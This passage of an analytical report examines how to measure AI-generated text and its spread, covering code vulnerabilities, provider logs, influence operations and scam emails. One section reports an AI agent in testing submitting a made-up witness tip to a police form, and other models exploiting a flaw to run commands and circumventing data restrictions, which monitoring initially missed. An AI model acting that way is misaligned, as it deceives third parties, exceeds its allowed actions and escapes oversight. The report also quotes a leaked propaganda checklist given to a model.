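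Changes in reporting also add noise to CVE counts. The Linux project gained the right to assign its own CVE numbers in February 2024 and then began issuing them for thousands of bug fixes (Epoch AI, 2026). This raised the totals for 2024 and 2025 without any change in the quality of the code.

A fair comparison would sort vulnerabilities by when they entered the code, not when they were published. Researchers could then compare flaws per line in AI and human code written in the same months and followed for the same length of time. Equal follow-up matters because flaws often take years to surface, and most AI code hasn't existed that long. The Georgia Tech tracker already identifies the commit that introduced each flaw, but it lacks a reliable count of how much of the surrounding code AI wrote.

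### What private repositories hide

Most companies keep their code in private repositories, so what outsiders know about AI use there comes from the companies. Google and Microsoft both said in 2025 that AI wrote more than 20% of their new code. Daniotti and colleagues take the similarity between such claims and their own 29% estimate as a sign that their results apply beyond open-source Python. The similarity is encouraging, but the companies may not be counting the same thing.

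Defects in AI-written code are even harder to see. The Georgia Tech tracker only includes flaws that have a public advisory and a public fix, so it can't cover closed-source products. A company that finds a flaw in its own website can usually fix it without telling anyone. Outsiders also don't see the AI mistakes that reviewers caught before release.

Liu and colleagues sampled only public projects with at least 100 stars, so their data would miss code written inside a bank or a small business. It isn't clear which way this biases the public evidence. A bank may review AI code more strictly than a volunteer project does, while a small business may put an agent-written application online without anyone reading it.

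Companies could run the same trace on their own code and also check whether an AI-written flaw caused a loss. They have the commit history and sometimes the records of their coding tools, and they know about outages and break-ins that they never made public.

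## What AI companies can see in their own logs

An AI company's logs record its model's output, so for as long as it keeps them, it can recognise that output without a watermark or a classifier. Companies use these logs to summarise what people do with a model and to investigate suspicious accounts. They could also use them to check whether a text found elsewhere came from the model. Chatbot logs are good evidence of what people asked for, but they normally don't show where an answer went after the user copied it.

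### Summaries of use

Nobody can read millions of conversations, so Anthropic built a system called Clio in which language models do the reading. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe in *Clio* (2024), it works in five steps:

1. A small model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
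2. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the conversations into k groups. It assigns each conversation to the nearest of k centre points, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
3. The software drops any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
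4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description.
5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description contains private information. The software then arranges the remaining groups into broader categories.

In one public test conversation, a user asked for a caption for a promotional video about why small businesses should use video marketing. Clio changed "video marketing" to "digital marketing" in its summary and grouped the conversation with other requests for social media captions. An analyst would learn that people use chatbots to write captions, but not whether this user posted one or how many people saw it.

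Tamkin and colleagues had staff review samples of Clio's work by hand. They also had Claude write nearly 39,000 artificial conversations on known topics, in 15 languages, and measured how many Clio put in the right broad category.

| What the researchers measured | Ordinary conversations | Potentially harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate summaries, in 200 real conversations | 93% | 98% |
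| Accurate group titles, in 183 groups | 99% | 96% |
| Artificial conversations in the right category | 94% | 84% |

The last row tests the whole sorting process, but it may overstate Clio's accuracy on real conversations because each artificial conversation came from a single assigned topic. In real conversations, the main mistake was leaving out some of the requests when a long conversation covered several topics. Tamkin and colleagues partly attribute the lower figure for harmful topics to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which also made the artificial conversations worse.

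A classifier that is 94% accurate can still misstate the size of a small category. Suppose there are 20 categories, and the classifier misplaces 6% of the conversations from each one, spreading them evenly over the other 19. A category that contains 1% of conversations would then appear to contain about 1.25%, and about a quarter of the conversations assigned to it would not belong there.

The wording of the questions can cause larger errors. In 2026 Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let three outside groups design their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that mistakes are hard to catch because nobody reads the conversations. If asked to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even where nothing went wrong, according to the paper's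 appendix. Anthropic withheld all the results of one question from a group at Oxford because it strongly suspected that poor wording had made them misleading. The instructions for describing groups of conversations also slightly favour clear descriptions of harm. A count of harmful conversations from this system could therefore be too high, and nobody outside Anthropic can measure by how much.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, also dispute that these steps are enough to protect users' privacy.

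### What the newest reports add

In its June report on the economic uses of Claude, Anthropic (2026) classified what each conversation produced. It found an output in 93% of conversations, most often an explanation (17%) or a document or report (15%). Of the conversations that produced a blog post or article, 81% were for work. Many of those posts probably ended up online, where they would add to the share of web pages written with AI, but the report doesn't include a count.

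Logs can help show how much of a text a person contributed, which classifiers estimate poorly. In Claude's chat and office products, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session in Claude Code contained a single human prompt. A company could also check whether a peer reviewer had pasted in detailed notes or only the paper. The two detectors that disagreed about ICLR reviews had to infer this from the finished text.

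A group at Stanford found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. If so, searches for exact wording will miss a lot of AI-assisted text. However, Claude judged this from the conversations alone, which don't show what people did with the text afterward.

Scientists' chat logs include uses of AI that word statistics can't detect. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a special ChatGPT plan. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. A scientist who uses ChatGPT only to understand other people's papers may leave no sign of it in their own. Of the survey respondents, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but this is a forecast by people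 who chose to enrol. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions with Claude and includes scenarios for how far AI could accelerate research.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, is trying to measure the effects of AI use. It had Claude estimate how long tasks in Claude Code would have taken without AI, and compared the estimates with the time the tasks actually took. Early results suggest that newer models save more time. METR also found that Claude's estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers.

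A correlation doesn't rule out a consistent bias. Suppose a task would take two hours without AI and takes one hour with it. If Claude doubles every estimate of the time without AI, its estimates still correlate perfectly with the true times, but AI appears to make the work four times as fast instead of twice as fast. The result is more useful for comparing models than for calculating the total time saved.

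### Checking a text against stored outputs

A company could also take a text found outside its systems and search its own records for it. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna et al., 2023) proposes this as a defence against people who reword AI text to get past a classifier.

The company stores each output, or only its embedding. When someone submits a passage, the software computes the passage's embedding, finds the closest one in the store, and reports a match if the two are similar enough. A common measure of similarity between embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them,

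cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when they point the same way. Rewording a passage changes its words much more than its meaning, so a paraphrase usually stays close to the original. The software can also compare the words themselves and give more weight to rare ones.

Krishna and colleagues tested the search on a store of 15 million outputs. It caught 80% to 97% of paraphrased passages while wrongly matching 1% of human-written ones. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, a 2023 survey, describes a later test in which five rounds of paraphrasing cut the accuracy of such searches by 75%, though it was unclear whether the passages still meant the same thing.

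These results come from 2023, and a large AI company today would need a far bigger store. An embedding of 768 two-byte numbers takes about 1.5 kilobytes, so a billion of them would fit in 1.5 terabytes. The main problem is coincidental matches, which become more likely with every stored output. To keep wrong matches to 1% of human passages, a company searching 15 million outputs would need the chance of a coincidence to be about 1 in 1.5 billion per comparison, assuming the comparisons are independent. With 15 billion outputs, it would need to be about 1 in 1.5 trillion. The company would have to require a closer match, which would miss more paraphrases, or search only certain dates or accounts. A short, ordinary sentence would match many outputs no matter who wrote it.

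A correct match can also be misleading. If a novelist asks a chatbot to fix the commas in a chapter, the logged output will be a nearly identical chapter. The company would need to look at the prompt to see that the novelist wrote the chapter.

Outsiders can't run this search because they don't have the company's logs. A company could offer a public search page, but then anyone with a copy of a colleague's letter could check whether the colleague had used a chatbot to help write it. Each company's search would also cover only its own models. The public checking tools that companies have released since 2023 look for watermarks or signed metadata instead.

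### From an account to a post

Investigators usually work in the other direction, from an account to the posts it helped to write. OpenAI's reports on banned accounts, including the one on the Rybar tweets, suggest a procedure like this:

1. Find a suspicious account and read its prompts and outputs.
2. Look for other accounts that belong to the same operator, for example because they use the same unusual prompt.
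3. Search public platforms for distinctive wording from the outputs, and check that each post appeared after the model wrote the text.
4. Examine the accounts that posted it. Their other posts provide new wording to look for in the logs, which may lead to more of the operator's accounts.

Clio can help with the first two steps. For safety work, Anthropic runs it without the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues describe a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but by looking at them together Anthropic found a network of automated accounts producing spam, which it removed. Staff review such cases before acting, since a group may include innocent users.

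The third step depends on choosing the right words to search for. For example, the article on the Ghanaian news site had lost its dashes, so a search for a phrase containing a dash could have missed it. Shorter phrases from between the dashes would still have matched.

The fourth step can implicate the wrong people. If 40 accounts post the same AI-written sentence, one may belong to the operator and the other 39 to people who copied it. The earliest post is a good lead, but the operator may have deleted it. Login records would be better evidence, but the platform holds them.

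### What the logs miss

An operator can split the work between companies. Suppose they draft an article in ChatGPT, translate it with Claude and make a picture for it in Gemini. OpenAI has an English draft that appears nowhere online, Anthropic has a translation of what looks like the user's own writing, and Google has only the picture. Anthropic's investigators could find the published article, but might never learn that AI wrote the original. If the operator does one of these steps with a model on a private computer, no company has a record of that step.

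Prompts may contain false claims, possibly including what the Indonesian romance scammers said about their income. People also lie to get past a refusal, for instance by calling a phishing email a training exercise. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot reliably determine what a user intends.

They also warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. This is partly because the third step removes groups that are too small. A propaganda team with three accounts would probably be missing from a published summary, although the safety version could still include it. A summary that shows no propaganda is therefore weak evidence that nobody used the model for it.

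Published summaries also leave out a lot of commercial use. The three outside studies excluded business customers and anyone using Claude through its API, the interface that lets other software call the model. A content farm that automatically generates thousands of web pages would probably use an API, so a study of how AI text gets onto the web would need API records.

Companies also decide what to release. In the pilot, Anthropic could review the work for accuracy, user privacy, its own confidential information, and information that would help people misuse Claude. The researchers were otherwise free to publish findings that Anthropic disliked. Apart from the withheld Oxford question, Anthropic removed or edited 1.8% to 3.3% of the groups in each study and gave the researchers a reason each time. This arrangement is much more open than publishing selected cases, but Anthropic still ran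 every query and had the final say over what data to share.

### When an AI agent sends the output itself

An AI agent can fill in forms and send messages without a person copying its output. Its log can therefore include these actions as well as the text, which a chatbot's log usually can't.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide and included a police tip form. Claude submitted the form as a made-up witness, writing "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," although the page did not describe a culprit. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal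 data or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms in general.

Anthropic found the submission in its test logs on 28 September, ten weeks after it was made, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company made the case public on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which also covers Claude models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and got around restrictions on paid data. Anthropic described the real-world impact of the cases it had found as "minimal". It did not name the organisations involved, saying that they had asked not to be named and that it wanted to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

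The public knows which police force received the tip because the Philadelphia Police Department issued its own statement. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the department criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident. It also said that the tip had gone to spam and that nobody had passed it on for investigation. Anthropic could see in its log that Claude had submitted the form, but only the police could establish that the tip had not misdirected a murder inquiry.

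The police had little chance of recognising the tip as AI-written. It was under 40 words, too short to identify reliably with a watermark or classifier, and it contained no telltale chatbot phrase. Without Anthropic's log, probably no one would have known that this unhelpful message from a stranger was written by AI.

Companies can find incidents in their logs only if they search for the right thing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an earlier search for tests in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts with internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in that set. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and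 Claude reviewed them.

That search found no other cases of similar or greater severity, and Anthropic published the result on 9 September. The police tip came to light 19 days later. It does not contradict that result, because Anthropic considers it much less serious than the break-ins, but a search for break-ins could easily miss a polite message in a public form. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

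Anthropic ran this test itself, so it had the whole record. When a customer builds an agent on Claude, Anthropic may have only part of the record. Its log would contain the model's instruction to submit a form, but the customer's software would submit the form and record whether the website accepted it.

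## How far AI-generated propaganda travels

In October 2026, OpenAI rated a covert Russian operation 5 out of 6 for how far it had spread, the first time it had given that rating. But the operators had mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, so the rating is weak evidence of how far AI-written propaganda travels. Better evidence comes from cases in which investigators could match published text to a model, where an item's reach seems to have depended mainly on who published it.

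### The Breakout Scale

An influence operation is a deceptive campaign to sway opinion while hiding who runs it. OpenAI's ratings use the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, an investigator of online propaganda, devised for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, in 2020. Nimmo now works at OpenAI as a principal investigator, according to OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025). The scale has six categories:

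| Category | How far the operation spread | Example from OpenAI's reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Posts against US data centres, June 2026 |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms | Iranian social media comments, October 2026 |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | The Rybar network's posts, February 2026 |
| 4 | Mainstream media | Articles by seven fake journalists working for an Iranian operation, October 2026 |
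| 5 | Celebrities and other prominent people | A Russian operation in Latin America, October 2026 |
| 6 | A policy response, violence or other concrete action | – |

The categories describe the kind of audience an operation reached, not the size of that audience. In an operation that OpenAI calls "Trolling Stone", fake accounts defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader detained in Argentina. Their Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions, but OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category 4 because some Argentinian news sites had published its articles. OpenAI put the Rybar operation, which it calls "Fish Food", only at the top of Category 3, although the network's main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers.

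A single success can also set the rating. Suppose each article an operation submits has a 2% chance of appearing in a mainstream outlet, independently of the others. With 10 articles, the operation has an 18% chance of at least one placement, which would put it in Category 4. With 100 articles, the chance is 87%. AI could raise an operation's rating just by helping it write more articles, even if they were no more convincing.

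### From Category 2 to Category 5

In May 2024, OpenAI reported on five covert influence operations, including two that researchers already knew well (Michigan Public, 2024). Doppelganger, a Russian operation, imitates the websites of real news organisations. Meta says the other, a Chinese operation called Spamouflage, is the largest covert operation it has ever disrupted. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, none of the five scored above Category 2.

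OpenAI rates only the operations it catches, and many of these still score low, so the rise from 2 to 5 does not show that AI propaganda has become more effective. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers a campaign of Chinese origin against building data centres in the US, and reports "no evidence of meaningful breakout". OpenAI put the campaign in Category 1, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers*. A connected network was spreading false claims about ChatGPT, which gave OpenAI some reason to exaggerate the campaign's impact, so the low rating is more credible.

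### What the Category 5 rating measures

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Category 5 operation "Dark Clark". The operators apparently used a fake persona called Mia Clark to control the research organisation, whose Latin American employees did not know whom they were working for. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them using its models to create campaign content.

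The operators claimed in these reports that one of their hoaxes was to email schools in Peru in May 2026 from a fake address that appeared to belong to Lima's education authority. In the email, they told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose memory divides Ukrainians and Poles. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

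Category 5 covers amplification such as a politician's reaction. But the hoax needed only a short email, which a person could easily have written without AI. The operators' overall impact is also unclear, because they took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Their reports helped OpenAI find real activity but also gave the operators a chance to impress their superior.

According to Antoniuk, ChatGPT helped the operators write scripts for audio recordings and forge documents that they passed off as leaks, and some of this material appeared online. Some of the operation's false claims reached enough people that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them. To measure how far ChatGPT's outputs spread, OpenAI would need to rate these items separately from the rest of the operation.

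The same problem affects lower ratings. In August 2026, OpenAI exposed a Russian operation that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* reports that the institute's website contained copied academic work and an index of national sovereignty that favoured Russia. OpenAI's models had written social media posts that sent people to the website but, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, had not written the website itself.

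Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Exposes Russian Influence Campaign Behind Fake Think Tank* reports that typical posts got few views, but related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 subscribers. OpenAI put the whole operation at the low end of Category 3. That rating doesn't measure the reach of AI-written text alone, because it also covers the institute's copied research.

### One prompt, very different audiences

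The six Rybar tweets that OpenAI found on X are better evidence about distribution, because ChatGPT wrote all of them in response to one prompt. The most-viewed tweet had about 2,600 times as many views as the least-viewed one, and its account had about 725 times as many followers. The larger account got about one view for every four followers, and the smaller one got about one for every 15.

Follower numbers can therefore explain most of the gap in views. The rest could come from the time of posting or the wording, but two accounts are too few to tell. Follower numbers can also be misleading. An X account that OpenAI found in another operation had 17,000 followers, but it had been created in 2014 under a different name, used for three days and then abandoned until 2024. OpenAI considers this typical of hijacked accounts, whose followers may never have chosen to follow the new owner.

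Engagement can be equally deceptive. Four Telegram accounts posted comments from another batch that the main Rybar user had generated, and two of the posts quoted the other two. A reader could have thought that four people were discussing the news. The quotations would also look like evidence of spread to a researcher who did not know that one ChatGPT user had generated all four comments.

### Getting into real news outlets

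In the Iranian operation that OpenAI calls "Bogus Bylines", long articles spread further than social media comments. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles, which were about the US-Iran conflict, and to write pitches to editors from seven fake journalists. OpenAI identified almost 100 articles that about a dozen outlets had published or republished, and put this part of the operation in Category 4. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew little engagement and which OpenAI put only in Category 2.

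The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, an average of about one a month for each fake journalist. A few people could write that many without AI, so AI probably improved the English or saved work more than it increased the volume. Darren Linvill, who studies propaganda at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the operators write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

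Category 4 covers a wide range of placements. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, although that does not show how many people read the articles. Another was the community section of the political website Daily Kos, where users can post without staff review, so placing an article there is less of an achievement than getting one past an editor.

Other operations had similar results. In "No Bell", a ChatGPT user who probably worked from Russia wrote articles that African news sites published under the name Dr Manuel Godsin. OpenAI found 53 articles with that byline but no credible evidence that Godsin exists. A photograph presented as Godsin matched one of a law student in St Petersburg. The operation's largest Facebook page had only about 3,000 followers, but the articles put the operation at the low end of Category 4. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that a Chinese operation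 had placed anti-American articles in mainstream Latin American outlets, the first time it had seen a Chinese actor do so.

According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI has observed that, among the 30 covert influence operations it has exposed in two and a half years, those that placed content in real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts. This is plausible, but if OpenAI judges reach by the Breakout Scale, the pattern is partly true by definition, because an operation enters Category 4 by getting into mainstream media. Comparing reader numbers would be a fairer test, but only the outlets have those figures.

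### Leaked instructions on 50 French websites

OpenAI can trace only text from its own models. *Propaganda Forensics* covers a Russian network that probably ran AI models on its own machines. The researchers collected 2,646 French articles published between December 2024 and December 2025 on 84 websites that imitated news outlets. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and Insikt Group, a team at the security company Recorded Future, had linked the sites to a Russian operation called Storm-1516. The collection is incomplete because some sites were already going offline.

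The researchers' language model flagged apparent leaks from the generating process on 50 of the 84 sites, in three groups:

- 115 articles contained the model's comments on its task, such as a note that the original article did not mention President Macron.
- 81 contained an identity that the model had adopted, such as an expert with over 30 years of experience. Most of these came from one site.
- 42 contained stray English.

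In total, 238 of the 2,646 articles contained a leak. If AI wrote the whole collection, as reports by Viginum and Insikt Group suggest, about 9% of the AI-written articles were published with a leak. The comparable figure for chatbot phrases in AI-assisted scientific papers was 0.1% or less. The French search covered more kinds of leak, but the difference is so large that the operators probably published most articles without reading them.

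Nobody checked the flags against human judgements, so the counts are approximate. One example of stray English was an invitation to subscribe and get new posts by email. The researchers attribute the invitation to the language model, but blogs often display one automatically.

The most revealing leak was a checklist at the top of an article about Ghislaine Maxwell, an associate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The model had gone through ten instructions and noted how it had dealt with each:

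1. Extract the article from the source.
2. Rewrite it in French.
3. Change it, but keep its essence and the people in it.
4. Leave out any mention of other media.
5. Condemn Macron.
6. Condemn Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.
7. Condemn Ukraine's military leaders.
8. Focus on France's economic problems, if the source mentions them.
9. Write positively about Vladimir Putin.
10. Leave out people whom the source does not mention.

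The resulting article about Maxwell also criticised Zelensky and praised Putin's "clear-sighted and objective vision". This is direct evidence of what the operators wanted, which no classifier or watermark could have provided.

The full checklist appeared in only one article, so the researchers tested whether the rest of the collection matched it by comparing the collection with 2,385 French mainstream press articles on similar subjects. On average, 11% of the sentences in the propaganda articles contained a quotation, compared with 32% in the press articles. The propaganda was also more subjective and became more negative towards the end of an article. About 10% of the propaganda articles shared more than half of their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% of the press articles.

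These differences are consistent with the instructions to leave out other media and condemn named leaders. But human-written propaganda also tends to quote fewer sources and express more opinions. The comments in the other 114 articles are better evidence that the operators used similar instructions widely.

### Which model wrote them

Insikt Group had concluded that the operators used versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 with the safety refusals removed. The researchers tested this with a method called RAIDAR, which assumes that a language model makes fewer changes when it rewrites AI text than when it rewrites human text. They had seven models rewrite every article in response to seven different prompts, and measured how similar each rewrite was to the original:

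similarity = 1 − d / L

Here d is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, and L is the length of the longer text. If a rewrite changes 300 characters of a 1,500-character article and keeps the length the same, its similarity is 0.8.

All three Llama 3 models that Insikt Group had named made fewer changes to the propaganda than to the press articles, as did Mistral and Zephyr, which is based on Mistral. Google's Gemma made more changes to the propaganda, and Alibaba's Qwen showed no significant difference.

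The results are consistent with the operators having used Llama 3, but they don't identify it as the source, since the difference was largest for Mistral. The operators may have used models from both families, or the two families may produce similar text. Gemma's result makes it less likely that the difference arose just because the propaganda was simpler or more polished than the press articles, since all seven models should then have changed it less.

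If the operators did run these models themselves, no AI company has logs of their instructions. The published articles still reveal those instructions and narrow down which models the operators used. The study did not measure how many people visited the 84 sites, so it provides no evidence of reach.

### One outlet before and after AI

DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet, was part of a Russian influence operation, and its articles show what changed when the operation started using AI. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) analysed 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023.

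Until September of that year, the site copied articles word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, and RT, a Russian state broadcaster. On 20 September it switched to AI rewrites of articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. One article from that day contained a leftover note saying that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

After DC Weekly switched to AI rewriting, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Wack and colleagues compared this with a busy earlier period, because output had dropped in the two months before the switch and including those months would have exaggerated the increase. AI rewriting doesn't obviously explain the increase, since copying and pasting was already quick. According to leaked notes, the operators also had AI score source articles by importance, which may have helped them choose more quickly what to publish. They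 may also have hired more staff or automated other steps at the same time, and the study had no similar site without AI for comparison.

The range of topics seems to have widened too. Wack and colleagues estimated how each article divided its attention among 28 topics and calculated the entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the article devoted to topic i. An article on a single topic scores 0, and one that covers many topics equally scores highest. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This measures the mix of topics within each article, however, and not across the site. A site with one article on each of the 28 topics would score 0. The wider range of sources is better evidence that coverage broadened.

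To measure persuasion, the researchers randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. They asked 880 American adults how far they agreed with an article's main claim after reading it. This measure was largely taken from *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not significant, and readers found the website about equally credible in both periods.

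This suggests that AI rewrites can persuade about as well as the human-written articles DC Weekly used to copy from partisan outlets. With only ten articles from each period, though, a few unusually strong or weak ones could hide a real difference. Survey participants were also paid to read articles they might never have opened otherwise. If DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles but had the same number of readers, its total influence may not have grown.

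### The case that distribution is the bottleneck

DC Weekly had plenty of text before it used AI, and a tweet takes only a minute to write. A large audience that trusts the publisher is much harder to get. If getting that audience is the main obstacle, AI mostly helps with writing, which was already easy. That would explain why so many AI-assisted operations reach almost nobody.

The Rybar tweets are the strongest evidence for this view. The Chinese unit whose status report passed through ChatGPT had thousands of fake accounts, but by its own count very few of its posts drew much engagement. OpenAI also observes that the two October 2026 operations it describes "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", and that AI made some of the work easier.

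But AI may also help with distribution. The Iranian operators used it to write to editors, who might not otherwise have replied to someone with weak English. To find out how much it helped, researchers would need to know how many pitches editors rejected, both with AI and without it. Placing 100 articles with 120 pitches would suggest that the operators were very convincing, whereas needing 5,000 pitches would suggest that they succeeded mainly by sending a lot of emails, which AI also makes easier.

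### What view counts leave out

View counts for individual posts can hide the effect of repetition. People are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes campaigns that exploit this by posting the same message repeatedly, and considers how AI could make them more effective. If a thousand posts got 57 views each, all from the same 5,000 people, each person would have seen the claim about 11 times on average, even though every post would look like a failure on its own. Testing for this effect would require platform records of who saw which posts, followed by surveys of those people over months.

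Some articles also serve a purpose even if hardly anyone reads them. Wack and colleagues believe that most of DC Weekly's content was there to make the site look like a real news outlet. The operators could then plant invented stories there. Members of the US Congress and tens of thousands of social media users repeated one of these, that Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. AI-written filler may have helped that story spread by making its source look genuine, but nobody has measured whether it would have spread less from a site with fewer articles.

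OpenAI rates covert operations, so its ratings also leave out propaganda that does not hide its use of AI. *Generative Propaganda*, a separate study with the same title as Wack and colleagues' paper, draws on interviews in India and Taiwan with people who make propaganda or work against it. In India, influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious because they wanted to persuade people rather than deceive them, and partly to reduce legal risks. Such material can reach large audiences through well-known accounts.

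Propaganda may also reach people through chatbots. A website with few human visitors could still influence a chatbot's answers if its articles end up in the chatbot's training data or in the search results it reads. An audit of ten leading AI tools found that they repeated false claims from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*).

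That figure is a share of the answers in an audit about known false claims, which ordinary users rarely ask about. It also does not show that the claims entered the models through training. A chatbot that searches the web could find a Pravda article just before answering, especially if few other sites discuss the claim. Researchers could separate the two routes by asking the same questions with web search turned off, and by comparing models whose training data ends before and after a claim first appeared. If only the later models repeated the claim without searching, training would be the likely cause, and view counts for the original articles would not reflect that spread.

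## Whether AI-generated scams take more money

The effects of scams are easier to measure than those of propaganda, because victims and investigators can add up the money lost. So far, those losses do not show that AI makes victims lose more. Cryptocurrency scammers who bought AI tools took in about 4.5 times as much as scammers with no known purchases, but that may be because richer gangs can afford more tools. The evidence that scammers use AI to write a large share of their messages is much stronger.

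Most of a scam happens in private messages, and the victim sees only fluent text that a person could have written. Many victims also never report what happened, and AARP, an organisation for older Americans, considers reported losses only a fraction of the true total. Automated filters do little to detect these scams. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports that three popular safety filters flagged none of the romance-scam conversations they were tested on, probably because each message looks like friendly conversation.

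### The AI share of malicious email

Email is easier to study because security companies collect the malicious messages they detect. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) worked with one such company, Barracuda, to study emails from February 2022 to April 2025. Like the researchers who studied web pages, they measured their detectors' false positives on text from before ChatGPT. They also tested the detectors on emails they had generated with AI.

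All three of Hao and colleagues' detection methods showed a steady rise in AI use after ChatGPT came out. The most precise method put the AI share in April 2025 at about 51% for spam and 14% for business email compromise, in which an attacker typically poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money. Hao and colleagues consider both figures conservative.

The 51% is a share of emails, so it could come from a few spammers. If ten spammers send equal amounts and one then uses AI to send ten times as much, that spammer sends 10 of every 19 emails, or 53%. This is realistic, because Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) shows AI-written spam emails that appear to be reworded versions of one another.

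The collection also contains only emails that Barracuda detected. If AI wording helps an email get past filters, the AI share among the emails people read could be higher. Most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken, so the shares may differ elsewhere.

AI seems to have changed the wording of these emails more than the schemes behind them. The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the human-written ones, but conveyed no more urgency. Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, said that AI-generated spam is not a worry as long as it remains text-based (Shein, 2025, *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*).

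The 14% figure matters more than the 51% because business email compromise causes much larger losses. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 191,561 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) about phishing and spoofing, with losses of $216 million. Business email compromise led to 24,768 complaints and $3.05 billion in losses, over 100 times as much per complaint.

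Newer figures are scarce. In February 2026, MIT Technology Review was still using the April 2025 estimate for spam, according to Barracuda (2026). BetaNews' *40 percent of BEC attacks are AI generated* reports a much higher estimate for business email compromise (BEC) from VIPRE, another security company. VIPRE probably defines BEC more broadly, since it classifies 49% of all the spam it detects as BEC. It also says that AI wrote the entire message only in some cases, so its 40% may include emails that AI only edited.

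### Two scam operations in OpenAI's logs

Provider logs cover the private conversations in a scam, which email filters miss. In a romance scam against Indonesian men, which OpenAI calls "Date Bait", a chatbot posing as a receptionist answered men who clicked on the scammers' advertisements, and human operators using ChatGPT took part in the later conversations. The scammers also had ChatGPT write daily reports that listed each target and the total amount they hoped to extract from him.

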